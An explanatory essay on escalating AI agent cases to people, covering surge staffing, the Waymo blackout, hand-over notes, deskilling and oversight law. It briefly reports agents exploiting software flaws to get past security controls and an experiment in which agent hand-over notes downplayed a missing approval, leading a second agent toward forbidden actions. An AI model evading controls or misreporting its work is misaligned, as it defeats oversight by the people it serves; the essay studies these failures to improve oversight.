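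Suppose the customer with the broken chair writes in. She mentions no injury, so the agent asks her for the details. It can't cite a written rule about damaged goods, which the third step requires even for a refusal, so it sends a manager the facts and asks only whether it may send an identical chair. The manager says yes and adds an exception for damaged goods to the policy. The next broken-chair case passes the third step, and a person only has to approve the agent's decision. After 30 correct decisions, the agent can send replacements without approval. Approving those 30 decisions costs $180, as much as three errors.

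The rule would still miss the customer who shares a name with someone else if the search tool shows only one account, because no fact seems to be missing, a written rule applies and the agent's record is good. If such a mix-up happened once in 1,000 cases and staff checked 5% of all cases, they would find one mix-up about every 20,000 cases, after the refund had gone to the wrong person. The address check described earlier would prevent the mix-up.

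## What the people who receive the cases need

An agent can hand over the right case at the right moment and still get a bad result. The cost threshold works only if somebody is free to take the case, understands it and still knows how to solve it. Any of these conditions can fail, and all of them are hardest to meet during a surge of unusual cases.

### Staffing for a surge

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions at once, and each has a 2% chance per hour of needing six minutes of a person's help. That makes 20 requests an hour, or two hours of work, which would fully occupy two people. Two people are too few, because requests arrive unevenly and people with no spare time never clear a backlog. With four people, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about half a minute, and about one request in six has to wait.

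Now suppose a shared fault, such as a broken payment system, raises the chance to 40%. The sessions produce 400 requests an hour, enough work for 40 people. In the first half-hour, 200 requests arrive and the four people answer 20. The last customer in the queue can expect to wait four and a half hours.

The company has to plan for such surges directly, because they barely raise the average load. If they take up 1% of all hours, the average is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.4 people, and a manager who staffs for the average would think four people plenty. The usual allowance for random variation is also too small. If sessions needed help independently, the number of requests per hour would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4, and 400 requests would practically never occur. Including the surges raises the standard deviation to about 38, but the mean plus three standard deviations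 is still only about 138 requests, roughly a third of what arrives in a surge.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) examines a related problem for centres that help driverless cars remotely. In its design, a car that needs help sends many questions at once, each about a different thing that might happen next. If 20 questions arrive together once an hour, starting on all of them immediately takes 20 people, even though only two would be busy on average. The researchers therefore chose staffing levels that kept the probability of exceeding capacity below a target. They found that remote centres would still need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. But they based their estimates on how often companies reported needing help in 2018, not on a disaster that affects a whole fleet.

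### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Its cars are not language-model agents, but they also ask people for help when they are unsure. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

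Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's regulator. The city's side appears in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cope well for several hours |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
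| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives 1,593 as the number of cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark signals. Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the length of the waits, so outsiders can't calculate how many more assistants it needed. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). This ratio works only if few cars need help at the same time.

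People trying to report the delays also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

More assistants would have helped, but how a company handles its queue also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that poor sorting of requests can cause much longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. Some stalled cars were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them could have mattered. Smith was speculating about Waymo's methods, but the county's transport authority reports that the company has since introduced a system for prioritising problems (SFCTA, 2026).

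Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has now added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The second change is probably more valuable, because one decision by a person can replace hundreds of separate answers. When its payment system fails, a shop could likewise group the requests and have one manager decide what to tell every affected customer.

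Such a fix covers only the kind of surge that somebody has foreseen. KQED (2026) reported that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

A system also needs a safe action to take while it waits for a reply. Waymo's cars waited where they were, sometimes in the middle of traffic. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that an agent's question include a few possible answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. For a refund, the default could be to leave the order unchanged and tell the customer when to expect a reply. For a patient who might be having a heart attack, waiting is dangerous, so the default should be to send her to emergency care.

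### What to put in a hand-over

Once somebody is free, they need enough information to decide without starting again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including the original task, what the agent tried, why it is asking for help, the current state of the work and a suggested next step that is clearly labelled as a suggestion. A person also needs to know what can't be undone and how long there is to decide. For the invented outage with a full disk and a network fault, a good hand-over might look like this:

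| The engineer needs to know | The agent's note |
|---|---|
| The facts | Since 2:10 pm, 73% of payments have failed. The database's disk was full. Somebody changed a network setting at 1:40 pm. |
| What was tried | I freed disk space at 2:20 pm. Failures fell to 33%. |
| What is uncertain | I don't know why a third still fail. I haven't tested the network setting. |
| What can't be undone | I deleted last month's log files to free the space. |
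| Time left | The disk will fill again at about 3:00 pm. |
| The decision | May I restore the old network setting? |

The third row is especially important because an engineer who read in the note only that the agent had fixed a full disk and that failures were falling might well go back to sleep.

Several companies' products already pass the conversation, or a summary of it, to the person who receives the case. But *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found no sign in the documentation of Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce products that these products check whether that person has understood the case.

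Experiments on hand-overs between AI agents show that a summary can mention a problem and still mislead. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a task that it must not finish yet, such as sending a document that lacked security approval. The agent always recognised the obstacle. A second agent had to act on a hand-over note without seeing the full rules. In one example, the note described the missing approval as a formality, and the second agent asked to send the document.

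The researchers took 64 hand-over notes and ran each through two set-ups. With the notes unchanged, the second agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added an explicit instruction to stop, the condition still to be met, the person who could approve the action, and a safe alternative. Leaving out the instruction to stop raised the rate to 7.0%, but it stayed at zero when any one of the other items was left out. In a separate test, stating only the unmet condition left the rate at 73.4%.

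These percentages are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the tasks were artificial and the second agent was instructed not to stop for mere caveats. An experienced person might ask about the approval. Still, "do not send this until security approves it" is safer for any reader than "security approval is pending", and it takes no extra effort to write.

A clear note is better than passing on everything. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested models that took over another model's unfinished software repairs. When a Claude model took over from a weaker one, it did worse with the full record than with a summary, even when told that another model had done the earlier work. People may have the same difficulty with a long transcript, and they read much more slowly.

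The best evidence on people comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at the end of every shift. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to use a fixed format covering how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of things to do and plans for what might go wrong. The doctor taking over repeats the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Other improvements may have contributed, since the study compared periods before and after the training, and the results don't show which part of the programme helped. Still, repeating a case back takes little time and can reveal a misunderstanding, so an agent could ask the person receiving the case to do it before a high-stakes decision.

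### Harder cases and less practice

A well-informed person may still lack the practice to solve the case. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to deal with abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the job, but gets less practice because the machine does the ordinary work. Operators who control a plant all day also know its state, while someone who steps in only during an emergency has to work it out first, under pressure. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

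Suppose ten engineers share 200 outages a year, or 20 each. If agents resolve 95% of them, each engineer handles one a year, and it will probably be a difficult one. Great Circle (2026) similarly argues that engineers learn what is going on in a computer system as a side effect of routine work, and may not notice the loss of that knowledge until something breaks.

In a 2026 blog post, *On-Call is Now Theatre*, the software developer Boris Tane proposed going further. Agents would respond first to every outage, fix what they could and page a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane has founded a company based on this idea. Engineers would not have to be woken at 3 am just to restart a program, and an agent can start work within seconds.

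In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) agrees that agents will probably resolve many outages, but worries mainly about a future outage that an agent tries to resolve and can't. In this forecast, the agent's repairs make matters worse, and people join only after several repairs have failed. They then have to understand the original fault, the effects of the repairs and the behaviour of an agent that may still be making changes. As evidence that agents act in unexpected ways, Hochstein cites a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents exploited unknown software flaws to get past security controls.

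The disagreement is mainly about whether an agent will recognise a novel problem before it does damage. The tests with injected faults give Hochstein some support, because agents often settled on the first plausible cause, though current models may be more careful. A company could get most of the benefit of Tane's proposal with less risk by limiting agents to a few reversible repairs. It would page a person if those didn't work, and stop the agent from making further changes once that person took over. Engineers would still need regular drills or a share of the routine outages to make up for the lost practice, which would reduce the savings.

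### Doctors who review AI advice

The clearest measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% a few months afterwards.

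The true fall could plausibly be between about 2 and 10 percentage points. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. The AI also only analysed images. But the doctors were experienced, and a drop within months suggests skill can fade faster than a hospital would expect.

Over-reliance is a separate problem, because a doctor whose skills haven't declined may still accept bad advice. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. If the errors affected only those three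 cases, the doctors who saw them scored about 23 percentage points lower on each, on average. All 44 doctors had been trained to use AI, so training didn't fully protect them.

Experience seems to help people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least and most experienced readers were both right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20% and 46%, respectively.

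These results matter most for atypical patients, because the agent's advice is most likely to be wrong for them. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the agent's, so they at least notice a disagreement. It could also slip in some cases with known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency counts as high-risk, while a shop's refund agent normally doesn't. Neither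 article sets staffing levels or a maximum wait.

The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as emergency triage and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A company has to check which date now applies to its system. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a loan refusal.

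California sets time limits instead. Its 15-minute rule for customer service starts in January 2027, and since July 2026 a state law has required driverless-car companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That law would rule out a 53-minute hold, but a quick answer doesn't always get a stalled car moved. San Francisco's fire department told city supervisors that remote operators sometimes can't move the car, so firefighters have to do it themselves.
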